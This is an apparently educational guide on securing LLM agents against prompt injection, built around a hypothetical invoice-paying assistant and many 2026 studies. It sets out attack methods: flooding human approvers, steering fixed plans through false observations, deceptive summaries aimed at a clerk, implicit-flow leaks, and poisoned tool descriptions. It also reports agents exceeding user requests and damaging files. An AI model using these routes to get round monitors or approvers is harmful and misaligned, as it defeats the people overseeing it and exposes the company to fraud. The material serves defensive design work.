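Someone has to label how trustworthy each tool's results are. Suppose a developer gives the assistant a tool for reading attachments and forgets to label its output. If the system treats unlabeled output as trusted, a hostile PDF can influence payments, and anyone is unlikely to notice because everything still works. Some systems trust data by default on purpose. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* describes memory systems that trace each item's origins and treat it as trusted when the evidence is inconclusive, to avoid blocking legitimate work.

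The opposite default is to treat unlabelled items as untrusted. This is safer, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that it leads to "silent over-blocking", in which legitimate actions fail without anyone learning why. *APPA* (2026) adds a third label, "Unknown", for the results of tools that nobody has labelled. A call that passes its checks with some labels unknown would also pass once somebody filled them in. The company can then add labels gradually, starting with the tools whose unknown results block the most work.

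A label can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer who can read an email from its sender and recipients, but any of them may have forwarded it. In the supplier register, staff verified the bank accounts, but each supplier chose its own name. If the company marks the whole register as trusted, a supplier can put an instruction in its name and the planner will treat it as trusted. Labeling each field separately avoids this.

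Software can't always trace where a value came from. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) notes that the marks on a value disappear once the value enters a model's conversation. FIDES therefore treats everything the model writes afterwards as tainted, which is why its labels spread. PACE spreads taint less because it matches values, but it can miss a value that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up, and it can't detect data that a tool reads without declaring it. Matching also produces false alarms, since a short value such as the invoice number 12 will appear in many unrelated emails.

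*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that looks for paraphrased content, influence on decisions, and data that returns through memory. In 400 test scenarios, it found substantially more of these flows than a baseline modelled on FIDES. NeuroTaint works offline, so it could help explain a false payment the next day but couldn't have stopped it.

No system of this kind can track data that a person copies by hand. If the clerk skips the call-back check and copies a new account number from an email into the supplier register, the system treats the number as trusted, and every later payment to it passes the system's checks.

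## Deciding which actions a person must approve

Even with rules, plans and labels, code can't make some decisions. Suppose Harlow Paper sends a bill for £2,400 when only £160 remains on its order. Code can detect that the bill exceeds the order, but not whether someone in the warehouse phoned to ask for more paper. The clerk can find out, and can also notice when a well-formed email to a registered address wrongly accuses a supplier of fraud.

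Approval is for judgements like these. Asking the clerk whether an account number matches the register makes little sense, because code compares them more reliably and the request uses up attention the clerk needs for harder cases.

### When the agent should ask

The simplest policy is to ask the person before every step that changes something. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant that reads files freely but needs approval for other tool calls. Under this policy, the person sees everything that matters, but also many harmless requests.

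An agent makes fewer approval requests if it asks only about actions that could do serious harm. The accounts assistant, for example, could ask only about payments above £5,000. But a thief could then avoid the check by sending a bill for £4,900. Severity scores also usually apply to a tool rather than to each use of it, so a friendly email and a libellous one get the same score.

The agent could instead ask for approval whenever untrusted data has influenced an action. This covers small payments and ordinary-looking emails that a stranger may have shaped. But nearly everything the accounts assistant does depends on an email, so it would ask almost as often as if every step needed approval, unless code endorses the routine cases first.

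A person can also approve a whole plan once. The programming agent Devin asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Approving a plan is most useful when the agent can't add steps afterwards. However, the plan for Friday's invoices lists the steps but not the amounts, so the clerk can't use it to judge an unusual payment.

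Some products let one approval last for a whole session, and others ask only when the agent wants to do something outside its sandbox. A session-wide approval is risky for payments, because approving one harmless payment would also approve any later ones in that session.

### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the requests were probably for safe commands, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. They may read plans more carefully, or just have more opinions about how to do a job than about a single command.

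A test is more informative when the right answer is known. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue". The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated reviewer that it sells. Neither fact easily explains why testers refused less often after more requests.

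Many people eventually stop approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

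*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. A company shouldn't conclude that an action is safe to automate just because its staff have approved it a hundred times.

According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code use full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. Anthropic found that experienced users approve automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more. Interrupting works when a mistake is easy to undo, as it often is in a code repository, but it works badly for bank transfers because the money may be gone before anyone notices.

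Sandboxing reduces the number of approval requests without requiring people to be more alert. In internal use, Anthropic measured an 84% reduction, which would cut 50 requests to 8.

### Standing rules and automated reviewers

Asking people to approve fewer actions doesn't always lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants reviewed every action themselves, others had a model handle the safest ones, and others set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

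Standing rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9. But participants who wrote them blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who approved each action and 54% for those helped by a model. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. When asked about unwanted actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Yan can't say why they were more lenient. The groups also weren't fully randomised, because later recruits all went into the standing-rules group.

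In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has moved most of the approving to a second model. This model reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so hostile text in a web page can't reach it directly. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers saw, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone too far, it missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

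Such a reviewer may well be more reliable than a tired person, but it isn't a deterministic control. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. The accounts assistant could use such a reviewer to screen draft replies before the clerk reads them, while the payment rule stays in ordinary code.

### What the approver needs to see

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. A compromised agent must not be able to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that then runs. A "yes" in the agent's own chat window fails the first condition if the agent can write there. An approval can fail the second if the agent writes the description that the person reads, because the agent can leave out a recipient.

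Under European payment rules, the code that a payer enters is valid only for the amount and payee shown on the screen. Approval of an agent's action can work the same way if trusted software writes the approval request from the actual tool call and then runs only that call.

Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the description of the action and 98% when trusted code wrote it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so it is unknown how much descriptions written by trusted code would help a human approver.

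A person can read an accurate description of a single action and still miss the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. An injected note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so only the file's history shows that something is wrong.

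The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The call, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
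| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. The further gain from linking them is uncertain, because the adjusted difference could be anything from 20 points better to 4 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the linked screen. Half of the requests in this study were harmful, so the volunteers were probably more watchful than a clerk who sees one harmful request a year.

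For Harlow Paper's bill, trusted code could write this:

```
Pay Harlow Paper £2,400, to its account in the register.
The order has £160 left. This bill is £2,240 over.
The amount comes from an email received on Thursday.
You may not be able to get this money back.
```

The last line follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that requests should show whether an action can be undone. If the clerk wants to read the supplier's explanation, it should appear in a separate box marked as text from outside the company. When the code lacks a fact, for example because the order system is offline, Hossain and colleagues would have the request show what is missing.

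### Flooding the approver

A compromised agent can keep asking until someone says yes. Aljumaily and colleagues studied this in simulation, with a formula in place of a human reviewer. The formula gives the probability that the reviewer catches a harmful request as

*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93^*k*.

*L*, the average number of requests that an ordinary task produces, represents the reviewer's fatigue. *k*, the number of attempts and requests the attacker has already made, represents the effect of pestering. If *L* is 0.6, the reviewer misses 26% of harmful requests at first and 64% after the attacker has made ten. An attacker who makes ten requests in a row has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one approved.

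The study counts an action as severe if it scores 8 or more on a ten-point harm scale. With a human reviewer and no monitor, a fully compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode. It still did so in 92.6% of episodes when the researchers removed the effects of fatigue and pestering, because a small chance of a mistake on each request adds up over many requests.

Approval reduced harm when a monitor screened the requests first. With hardened argument checks, it cut the compromised model's average harm from 2.92 to 1.70. With the strictest monitor, the benefit depended on which actions needed approval. Requiring it only for severe actions left average harm at 0.69, because the monitor had already blocked all of them. When the researchers also required approval for any action scoring 3 or more after the agent had read untrusted data, average harm fell to 0.26, with 0.57 approval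 requests per ordinary task. That harm figure ranged from 0.11 to 0.39, depending on how quickly the simulated reviewer tired.

The threshold for untrusted data mattered most. The attacks that got past the monitor mainly involved false reports, which score 3, so raising this threshold to 5 generally removed the benefit of requiring approval. Raising the general threshold from 8 to 10 cut approval requests by about a third without increasing harm. With a weaker monitor, however, the same change raised the rate of severe actions from 1.7% to 7.7% when the tracking of untrusted data failed completely. Some approval requests should therefore depend on severity alone, in case the labels on untrusted data are wrong.

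The researchers also tried capping the number of requests in an episode, with code refusing every request beyond the cap. Without a monitor, severe actions occurred in 17% of episodes with a cap of one request, 37% with two, 73% with four and 98% with eight, so only a very low cap gives much protection. With the strict monitor in place, a cap of one reduced the remaining harm from 0.24 to 0.04 in a separate run and lowered the task completion rate by about half a percentage point.

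The numbers come from a simulation that assumes a reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests when rested and unhurried. Anthropic's testers missed 86%, so real approvers may do worse than the simulation suggests. This strengthens the case for having a monitor check requests before they reach a person.

Caps on approval requests are still uncommon. Kodathala and colleagues measured seven programs for running agents and found none that limited a flood of requests within a run. Their own design does limit requests, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver. Claude Code's auto mode has a related limit on blocked actions. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

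### Scoring an agent by how seldom it needs a person

Tests of secure agents usually count any action that needs approval as a failure. Kolluri and colleagues consider this unfair, because they compare such agents with undefended ones that would need a person to watch every important action in real use. They propose two measures of autonomy. One is the total number of human interventions across all the tasks that the agent completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* interventions each:

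TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with *k* or fewer interventions) / (all tasks).

They ran agents on AgentDojo without attacks, counted every action that the security policy couldn't clear, and assumed a person would approve each one. The table gives the results with GPT-5.

| Agent | Interventions | Tasks completed with none | Tasks completed with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 35.1% | 72.3% |
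| Asks only when labels fail the policy | 40.4 | 43.4% | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1% | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7% | 80.0% |

Prudentia, the version of FIDES whose planner has access to the policies, did as much without human help as the ordinary agent did with unlimited approvals. It avoids reading untrusted data when it doesn't need to, and can ask for one endorsement instead of several approvals. A set of simple web tasks needed no human intervention, because tasks such as posting a comment don't require the agent to act on what strangers have written.

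With GPT-4o, an older model, Prudentia needed 23.8 interventions and FIDES only 7.8. But FIDES completed fewer tasks, and the total excludes interventions on failed tasks. An agent can therefore look more independent by failing more often, so intervention counts need to be read alongside task completion.

Neither measure reflects how hard each decision is. Endorsing a long email counts the same as approving one payment, although the email takes longer to check and is easier to misjudge. The labels also address only security. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can't replace a person who catches the model's own mistakes, such as paying the right supplier for the wrong invoice.

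### Thresholds for the accounts assistant

Suppose the assistant handles 40 invoices and 25 outgoing emails in a week. The company could set its thresholds as follows.

| Action | Number | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Payment within the order, up to £5,000, to an established account | 31 | Runs it |
| Payment within the order, above £5,000 | 2 | Asks |
| First payment to a new or changed account in the register | 1 | Asks |
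| Payment for more than the order has left | 4 | Asks |
| Payment to an account that isn't in the register | 2 | Refuses and returns the invoice |
| Payment notice from a fixed template, to a registered address | 15 | Runs it |
| Reply drafted by a model, to a registered address | 10 | Asks |

The clerk gets 17 requests, or three or four a day. Asking about every payment and email would produce 65 requests, and so would asking whenever untrusted data is involved, because the amounts on the invoices and in the payment notices all come from emails. Asking only about payments above £5,000 could leave as few as two requests, but then nobody would read the replies or question smaller bills that exceed their orders.

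Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took 33 seconds per request with the linked screen. At that rate, the clerk would spend about nine minutes a week on 17 requests, or about 36 minutes on 65. Some will take longer because the clerk has to ask the warehouse what it ordered. Most of the requests are for replies. If the clerk almost never changes them, the company could replace the common ones with fixed templates, which is safer than letting the model send its own wording unread.

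The company could allow one request per invoice and three per supplier per day, and put anything further in a queue with a warning. A cap of one request per episode would be too low, because Friday's payment run may produce seven legitimate requests. Someone who isn't in the register can't trigger any requests, since the code refuses both payments and emails to unregistered recipients. Someone who has broken into Harlow Paper's mailbox could send dozens of bills, but only three would reach the clerk as requests that day. Harlow Paper's genuine bills might also have to wait in the queue.

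If the clerk is away, requests should wait, and the code should never treat silence as approval. A request still unanswered at the end of the next working day should go to a named colleague with the same authority.

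## Attacks that remain when the controls work

Suppose the company has all these controls in place and they work as designed. Code checks every payment against the supplier register and the open orders, the planner never reads email, labels record where data came from, and the clerk decides doubtful cases. An outsider still chooses some of what the assistant handles, such as the amount on a bill or the wording of a question. Many of the remaining attacks use those choices without breaking any rule. Others exploit assumptions behind the controls, for example that the supplier register is correct.

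### False values in permitted actions

In the real-model tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, the only attacks that got past the strictest monitor falsified a report on pressure readings that the user had asked for. With the larger model, 12 of 156 attacks across 13 tasks did this. If the attacks were divided equally among the tasks, the pressure task had 12, so the larger model apparently falsified the report every time.

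A low average attack success rate can hide one task with no protection. Repeating the attacks would hardly change the average, because the monitor still blocks them on the other 12 tasks. The researchers estimate that an attacker with ten attempts per task would succeed on about 8% of tasks.

Stricter checks on the arguments can't fix this, because the tool, the file and the format are what the user asked for, and only the statement about the pressure is false. Code could catch the false statement by comparing the report with the sensor's record, if it has access to one. The test probably undercounted such reports, because it counted only those that contained the attacker's exact phrase.

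The harm from a false report depends on what people do with it. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, a fully compromised model caused average harm of only 0.69, because writing a file counts as 3 out of 10 whatever the file says. If a false report counted as 9, the score for changing equipment settings, the average would be about 2.1. The researchers advise operators who take false content more seriously to lower the threshold for human review.

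A model that reads the text can help. When the researchers marked untrusted text and added a detector on top of the strictest monitor, none of the 156 attacks succeeded with either model. The larger model completed every ordinary task, but the smaller one's completion rate fell from 71% under the monitor alone to 44%. The attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody tried to get past the detector. In the simulation, the extra layers made no difference once the attacker fully controlled the model.

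The equivalent attack on the accounts assistant is a bill for slightly too much. If Harlow Paper delivers £1,840 worth of paper and bills £1,990 with £2,000 left on its order, the payment rule allows the payment because the account and the order are both correct. The company loses £150. Overcharging by more than £160 on this order would trigger a request to the clerk. Comparing each bill with the warehouse's delivery record would catch the £150 overcharge too.

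### Weaknesses in ten applications

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their design patterns to ten applications and, for most of them, discuss what an attacker could still do. The table gives one protected design for each application.

| Application | Design | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | A separate model sorts each file into a fixed category | Get a hostile file moved or copied to the wrong place |
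| Database assistant | The model writes its code before seeing any data, and the code runs in a sandbox | Leak data through the analysis or its charts |
| Email and calendar assistant | A quarantined model drafts replies that the planner can't read | Put hidden data, false instructions or a new injection in a reply |
| Customer service chatbot | The system runs only requests that resemble those on a fixed list | Make a request match the wrong entry |
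| Booking assistant | A quarantined model rates each hotel | No weakness listed |
| Product recommender | A separate model turns each review into fixed categories | Praise a product in every category |
| CV screening | A separate model scores each CV | Raise the applicant's own score |
| Medicine leaflet chatbot | The chatbot shows only passages from the leaflet | Keep relevant warnings out of the answer |
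| Medical diagnosis chatbot | The model records symptoms in a form without free text | No injection through the form |
| Programming assistant | The agent sees only a strictly formatted description of outside code | Try to fit an injection into that format, which is unlikely to work |

The answers can still be unreliable in the two entries without a weakness, because the designs block instructions but don't check whether the facts are true. A hotel can exaggerate its facilities to the model that rates it, and a patient can report symptoms that aren't real.

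Reading each document separately limits the damage. An applicant can hide a line in a CV that makes the model overstate the applicant's experience, but that line can't lower anyone else's score. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an applicant could also gain an unfair advantage by writing an impressive CV. But when only one candidate can win, an inflated score can still harm the others. If the accounts assistant ranked quotes from ten suppliers, a supplier that got a false low price into its own form could win the order without changing the other nine quotes, so the company would have to check the winning quote before ordering.

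One remedy is to have the model cite the passage behind each claim, so that a person can check it. In the product recommender, a citation may expose a false reason for choosing a toaster, but it doesn't explain why the other toasters weren't chosen, so an attack that discredits a rival product can go unnoticed.

The email case is closest to the accounts assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that even mail to colleagues is not safe enough to send unchecked. Such mail keeps data inside the company, but an attacker could use a false message to get a colleague to approve a sensitive action or ignore an alert. A rule that checks only the recipient would allow this, and would also let the assistant send Harlow Paper a reply that appears to come from its own customer and contains a link to a fake payment page.

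Ordinary code can remove links and invisible characters from every draft, but it can't remove false sentences, so the clerk still has to read the replies a model writes.

### Steering a plan into the wrong branch

A plan fixed in advance still has to respond to what the agent finds, so it contains branches. An outsider may be able to supply the observation that determines which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They demonstrated it on agents that look at a screen and click, using malicious advertisements on otherwise legitimate websites.

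The first attack used a fake cookie notice. Plans for web tasks usually include a step that closes such notices, so an attacker can expect one without knowing much about the task. Following its plan, the agent clicked on the fake notice and landed on the attacker's site. The planner couldn't have limited the step to a particular page because it never receives information about which page is open.

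Foerster and colleagues tried two ways to catch the attack. One compared the click with the page's underlying structure, where ordinary banner advertisements carry an identifying label. This check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used ordinary banners. But some advertising formats let the advertiser write part of the page structure, so the attacker could replace the label.

For those formats, the researchers added a second vision model, from a different developer, to examine the screenshot. This combined check flagged 5 of 10 attacks. In up to five runs of each of 17 ordinary tasks, the structure check raised a false alarm on four tasks and the combined check on three. Almost all the false alarms were genuine cookie notices, which a good fake closely resembles. A stricter setting would catch more fakes but would also stop more legitimate work.

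In the second attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the vision model misreport something elsewhere on the page. The plan required a link to a database of natural products, but the model chose a link to one particular drug, with the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The page structure and the link were genuine and the explanation fitted the request, so neither check found anything wrong, even when set to accept many false alarms. The researchers calculated the image using the internals of a small open model and left attacks on several vision models at once to future work, so the result is weaker evidence about closed models.

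Cross-checking also raised token use, from 1.88 times that of an undefended agent with the fixed plan alone to 6.57 times with both checks added.

The possible harm depends on what the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues compare several goals an attacker might have.

| Attacker's goal | What the attack needs |
|---|---|
| Send the agent to a hostile site | One false observation during a routine step |
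| Make the task fail | One false observation |
| Make the agent click on a chosen item | A convincing imitation, or an altered image that passes the checks |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A plan that includes this step, a logged-in agent, and at least two false observations that agree |
| Steal data | A plan that reads data and then sends something, with both steps misled |
| Add an action that isn't in the plan | Impossible, because untrusted content can't change the plan |

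This is reassuring for an agent that only looks things up, but less so for the accounts assistant. Its plan includes a weekly payment, so the assistant depends on the payment rule to check the arguments.

Branches that lead to no action are easier to overlook. Suppose the assistant's program skips an invoice when an email says the supplier has cancelled it. A stranger could write that Harlow Paper has cancelled its latest bill, and the quarantined model could report the bill as cancelled. The assistant would then never call `pay_invoice` for that bill, so the payment rule would never run. Harlow Paper would go unpaid and might stop delivering. The program could accept cancellations only from the supplier's registered address, but this wouldn't help if an attacker controlled that mailbox. Code could also write a daily list of skipped invoices, with the reason for each, to give the clerk a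 chance to notice a false cancellation.

When the company reuses a reviewed program every week, programmers can inspect its branches, but a supplier who regularly deals with the assistant can also learn them. The company should assume that attackers know the program, and should make sure that the outcome of every branch is acceptable, including the branches that do nothing.

Narrower questions also make an agent harder to steer. Some of the fake cookie notices failed because the plan specified a button and the advertisement contained only an image. Likewise, the accounts program could request the number of the cancelled invoice and look it up, instead of relying on a judgement of whether an email seems to cancel something.

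### Text that deceives the reader

The assistant's answers to the clerk aren't tool calls, so the payment and mail rules don't check them. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks whose only effect is misleading text. But people act on what they read, and they often have more authority than the agent.

Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to summarise this week's messages about bank details. A thief has written from Harlow Paper's mailbox, and the quarantined model's summary reads: "Harlow Paper has moved to a new account. Your manager has confirmed the change by phone." The assistant can't edit the supplier register, but the clerk can, so the injection becomes a confidence trick aimed at the clerk. The clerk sees the false claim in the company's own software, without the sender's address or any odd phrasing that might have looked suspicious.

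A false summary can do as much damage as the reader's own authority allows. One of a newsletter may waste five minutes, but if a summary gives false bank details for a supplier, every later payment meant for that supplier can go to the wrong account.

A hostile instruction can also reach the user through the work an agent produces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a programming assistant that isn't allowed to download a malicious software package. Without breaking that restriction, the assistant can refer to the package in the code it writes, and the user may then install it when the program fails to run.

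Quoting the original text helps the reader judge a summary, but an accurate quotation can mislead by omission. In the medicine leaflet case, every passage is quoted word for word, but an attacker who manipulates the search can still keep out the warning against taking the drug with another one. In the accounts inbox, a reply could quote Harlow Paper's new bank details and leave out a later message saying that its mailbox had been hacked.

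The company can show facts from its own records separately from what a model has read. Code could write "One invoice paid, £1,840" directly from the bank's confirmation. The model's summary would appear in a separate box, as in approval requests, with the sender's address and a link to the original email in the company's mail system. This wouldn't prevent every deception, but the clerk could tell which statements rest only on an email.

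The call-back check gives better protection for bank details, because the clerk makes the call whether or not the summary looks suspicious. The company should also not accept the assistant's summary as evidence that the call took place.

A deceptive answer can also mislead other software. If the clerk forwards the summary to a colleague whose assistant reads it, the thief's wording arrives from a trusted address. Each assistant should therefore treat forwarded text as untrusted, even when a colleague sends it.

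### Leaks through behaviour

An agent can reveal a secret without writing it down. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants that held sensitive information about one person while dealing with others. In one attack, an outsider shared a page that mixed true and invented records and asked the assistant to clean it up. The assistant refused to delete some entries, which revealed that those were the true ones.

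The assistant's prompt required it to check identity and get consent before answering a request for information. But tidying a page doesn't look like such a request, so the model never started the check. In another attack, the outsider asked the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document. In a third, the request came through one channel and the assistant disclosed the information on another. None of the three attacks needed a prompt injection, and they leaked 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks the prompt was designed to resist.

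Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which moves the check outside the conversation. Its code intercepts every attempt to write or share and looks up which records need protection. In a test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the page-cleaning attack had a leak rate of 34.7% under another prompt-based defence and zero under FlowSeal. Across all their tests, FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of items and completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. A language model still judges whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, so part of the decision isn't deterministic.

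Ordinary programs can leak in a similar way. Suppose the assistant knows the company's confidential paper budget and runs these three lines before writing to Harlow Paper:

```
subject = "Thanks for your invoice"
if budget > 50000:
    subject = "Thank you for your invoice"
```

Harlow Paper could tell from the wording of the subject line whether the budget exceeds £50,000, although neither version contains the budget itself. This is an implicit flow, in which information passes through a condition instead of a copied value.

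Code that updates labels while the program runs catches only half of this leak. If the budget is above £50,000, the third line runs because of a secret, so the code marks the subject as secret and refuses to send the email. If the budget is lower, the third line never runs, so nothing marks the subject and the email goes out. Harlow Paper can then tell whether the budget is above £50,000 by whether an email arrives.

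*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies this gap in CaMeL, whose interpreter raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs. With one more variable, a program can send the email exactly when the secret condition is true. Analysing both branches before the program starts can close the gap, but it restricts more harmless data. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their system for groups of agents inherits CaMeL's gap. In their system, the gap could affect integrity as well as secrecy, because a value that depends on untrusted data may keep a trusted label and pass into another agent's instructions.

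One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but someone who can rerun the program with different thresholds can halve the budget's possible range with each answer. Twenty answers are enough to find any whole number of pounds up to about a million, because 2^20 is 1,048,576. This is why *The LLMbda Calculus* objects to CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. A limit of three attempts would restrict the leak to about three such answers.

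Errors and delays can leak information too. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks in their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error that an attacker could trigger. The designers also discussed a timing leak, which their implementation reduces.

Formal proofs often leave out such effects. The guarantee in *The LLMbda Calculus* doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory system for agents and gives machine-checked proofs, but they don't cover leaks through termination or timing. The system gives the agent no clock, but someone outside could still measure response times.

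The danger to the accounts assistant is modest as long as outsiders can't write its programs. A stranger can't add a line that tests the budget, so the attack works only if the fixed program already contains something similar. But a supplier can learn the approval threshold from its own bank statements. If the assistant pays bills of up to £5,000 within minutes and larger ones wait a day for the clerk, a few bills on either side of the limit will reveal it. A dishonest supplier can then keep every inflated bill below £5,000.

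Paying all approved invoices in one run on Friday would hide most of this difference. Outsiders should also get the same acknowledgement whatever the assistant decides, with no error message identifying the failed check. These measures cost little, but they delay suppliers' payments and make it harder for an honest supplier to correct a mistake. The payment rule should still work even if a supplier knows the threshold, which is another reason to compare every bill with its order and delivery record.

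Reading the assistant's answers doesn't reliably reveal leaks. *Silent Egress* (2026) examined network traffic and found that agents could send out sensitive data through tool calls without any sign of it in the visible text. The company should therefore check what the assistant sent through the mail server and the bank, including free text such as payment references.

### Text that is trusted by mistake

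Every control relies on some source that it does not check. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider an agent's control flow intact if only the user's instruction and other trusted information determine its plan. Tool descriptions count as trusted information, so a hostile description can change the plan while the control flow still meets this definition.

Tool descriptions matter more when the agent plans in advance, because the planner uses them to write its program. Suppose the company installs an add-on that reads PDF invoices, and the add-on's description contains an instruction to pass it the supplier register "for matching". The planner may include that step in every program. The labels don't prevent this if the company has marked the description as trusted, and neither does a list of allowed tools, which includes the add-on because the company installed it.

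An add-on's own code can also do harm, whatever its description says. The payment rule would still refuse a transfer to an unregistered account if the add-on had to use `pay_invoice`, but it wouldn't stop the add-on from copying the register to its maker's server. Aljumaily et al. and Shim et al. both assume that the tools can be trusted, so their results don't cover this attack. A compromised add-on can misuse any data and connections it has access to, and it may go unnoticed because it also does its normal job.

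The company can limit the danger by writing the descriptions itself, keeping each add-on at a fixed version, and reviewing every update before installing it. The PDF reader should run in a sandbox without network access, since it needs only the file it is reading. Reviews take time, so a busy company may be tempted to accept updates automatically.

Configuration files need similar care, because many agents load standing instructions from one at the start of each session. If the accounts assistant can edit that file, or if the file is in a folder shared with suppliers, text from an email can end up in it, and the assistant may treat that text as the operator's instruction the next day. The assistant should be able to read the file but not change it.

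Users can introduce hostile text themselves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer who copies a malicious prompt into a shop's chatbot. The chatbot looks up the customer's own data and sends it out through a link or an image in its answer. An identity check doesn't help, because the request came from the right person. The accounts assistant could offer a separate box for pasted text, which code would label as untrusted, but the clerk would still have to use it.

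Text can also gain trust by passing between agents, which is the boundary laundering that Peters-Gill and colleagues found. In another of their 2026 laboratory tests, the user asked the system to send two people feedback on their websites, and one website contained an instruction to send a malicious link to somebody else. The coordinating agent pasted the feedback into its request to the agent that handles Slack messages, and the Slack agent then planned to send the link as well.

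Every attack that succeeded when CaMeL ran on each agent separately worked this way. The researchers planted the attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how often such attacks happen in practice. The company would still need to check for the same mistake if it connected its accounts assistant to a purchasing assistant.

### A changed account in the supplier register

The accounts assistant relies on the supplier register more than on any other source. Suppose the thief with access to Harlow Paper's mailbox changed the company's phone number first and then its bank account. The call-back check would have reached the thief, and the clerk would have updated the register.

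When Harlow Paper's next genuine bill for £1,840 arrives, the planner writes its usual program and the quarantined model reads the bill correctly. Code looks up the account in the register and finds the thief's account with a trusted label. The amount is within the order, so the payment rule would normally allow the payment. Because the account has changed, the company's approval rules first send a request to the clerk. The clerk remembers making the call and approves the request, so the money goes to the thief even though the controls worked as designed.

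Later payments to the same account may need no approval. If Harlow Paper sends a similar bill every week for new orders and complains only after four have gone unpaid, the company loses £7,360. Each bill is genuine, so comparing bills with orders and deliveries wouldn't reveal the theft.

The best time to stop this attack is before the register changes, by checking any new phone number separately. Someone other than the clerk who made the change should approve the first payment, and the request should show when each detail changed and who confirmed it. Notifying Harlow Paper at its old phone number or postal address would give it a chance to object. Holding the first payment for a few days would allow more time for an objection, but it would also delay payment to suppliers who really have changed banks.

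The table sets this attack beside the others, with the stranger's original demand for £9,600 as a comparison.

| Attack | Payment and mail rules | Fixed plan | Labels | Clerk's approval | What reduces the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email demands £9,600 for an unlisted account | Refuse it | Keeps the demand from the planner | Mark the account as untrusted | Not needed | Already stopped |
| Supplier overcharges within its order | Allow it | No effect | Amount passes after the order check | Not asked below £5,000 | Compare with delivery records |
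| Reply contains a false statement or harmful link | Allow a registered recipient | No effect | Restrict secrets, not falsehoods | May catch it | Remove links, use templates |
| Stranger falsely cancels a bill | No payment to check | Already contains this branch | Mark the email, but no call to block | Not asked | Check the sender, list skipped bills |
| Summary persuades the clerk to change the register | No tool call to check | No effect | Can show that the text came from outside | The clerk is the target | Show the source, call the supplier |
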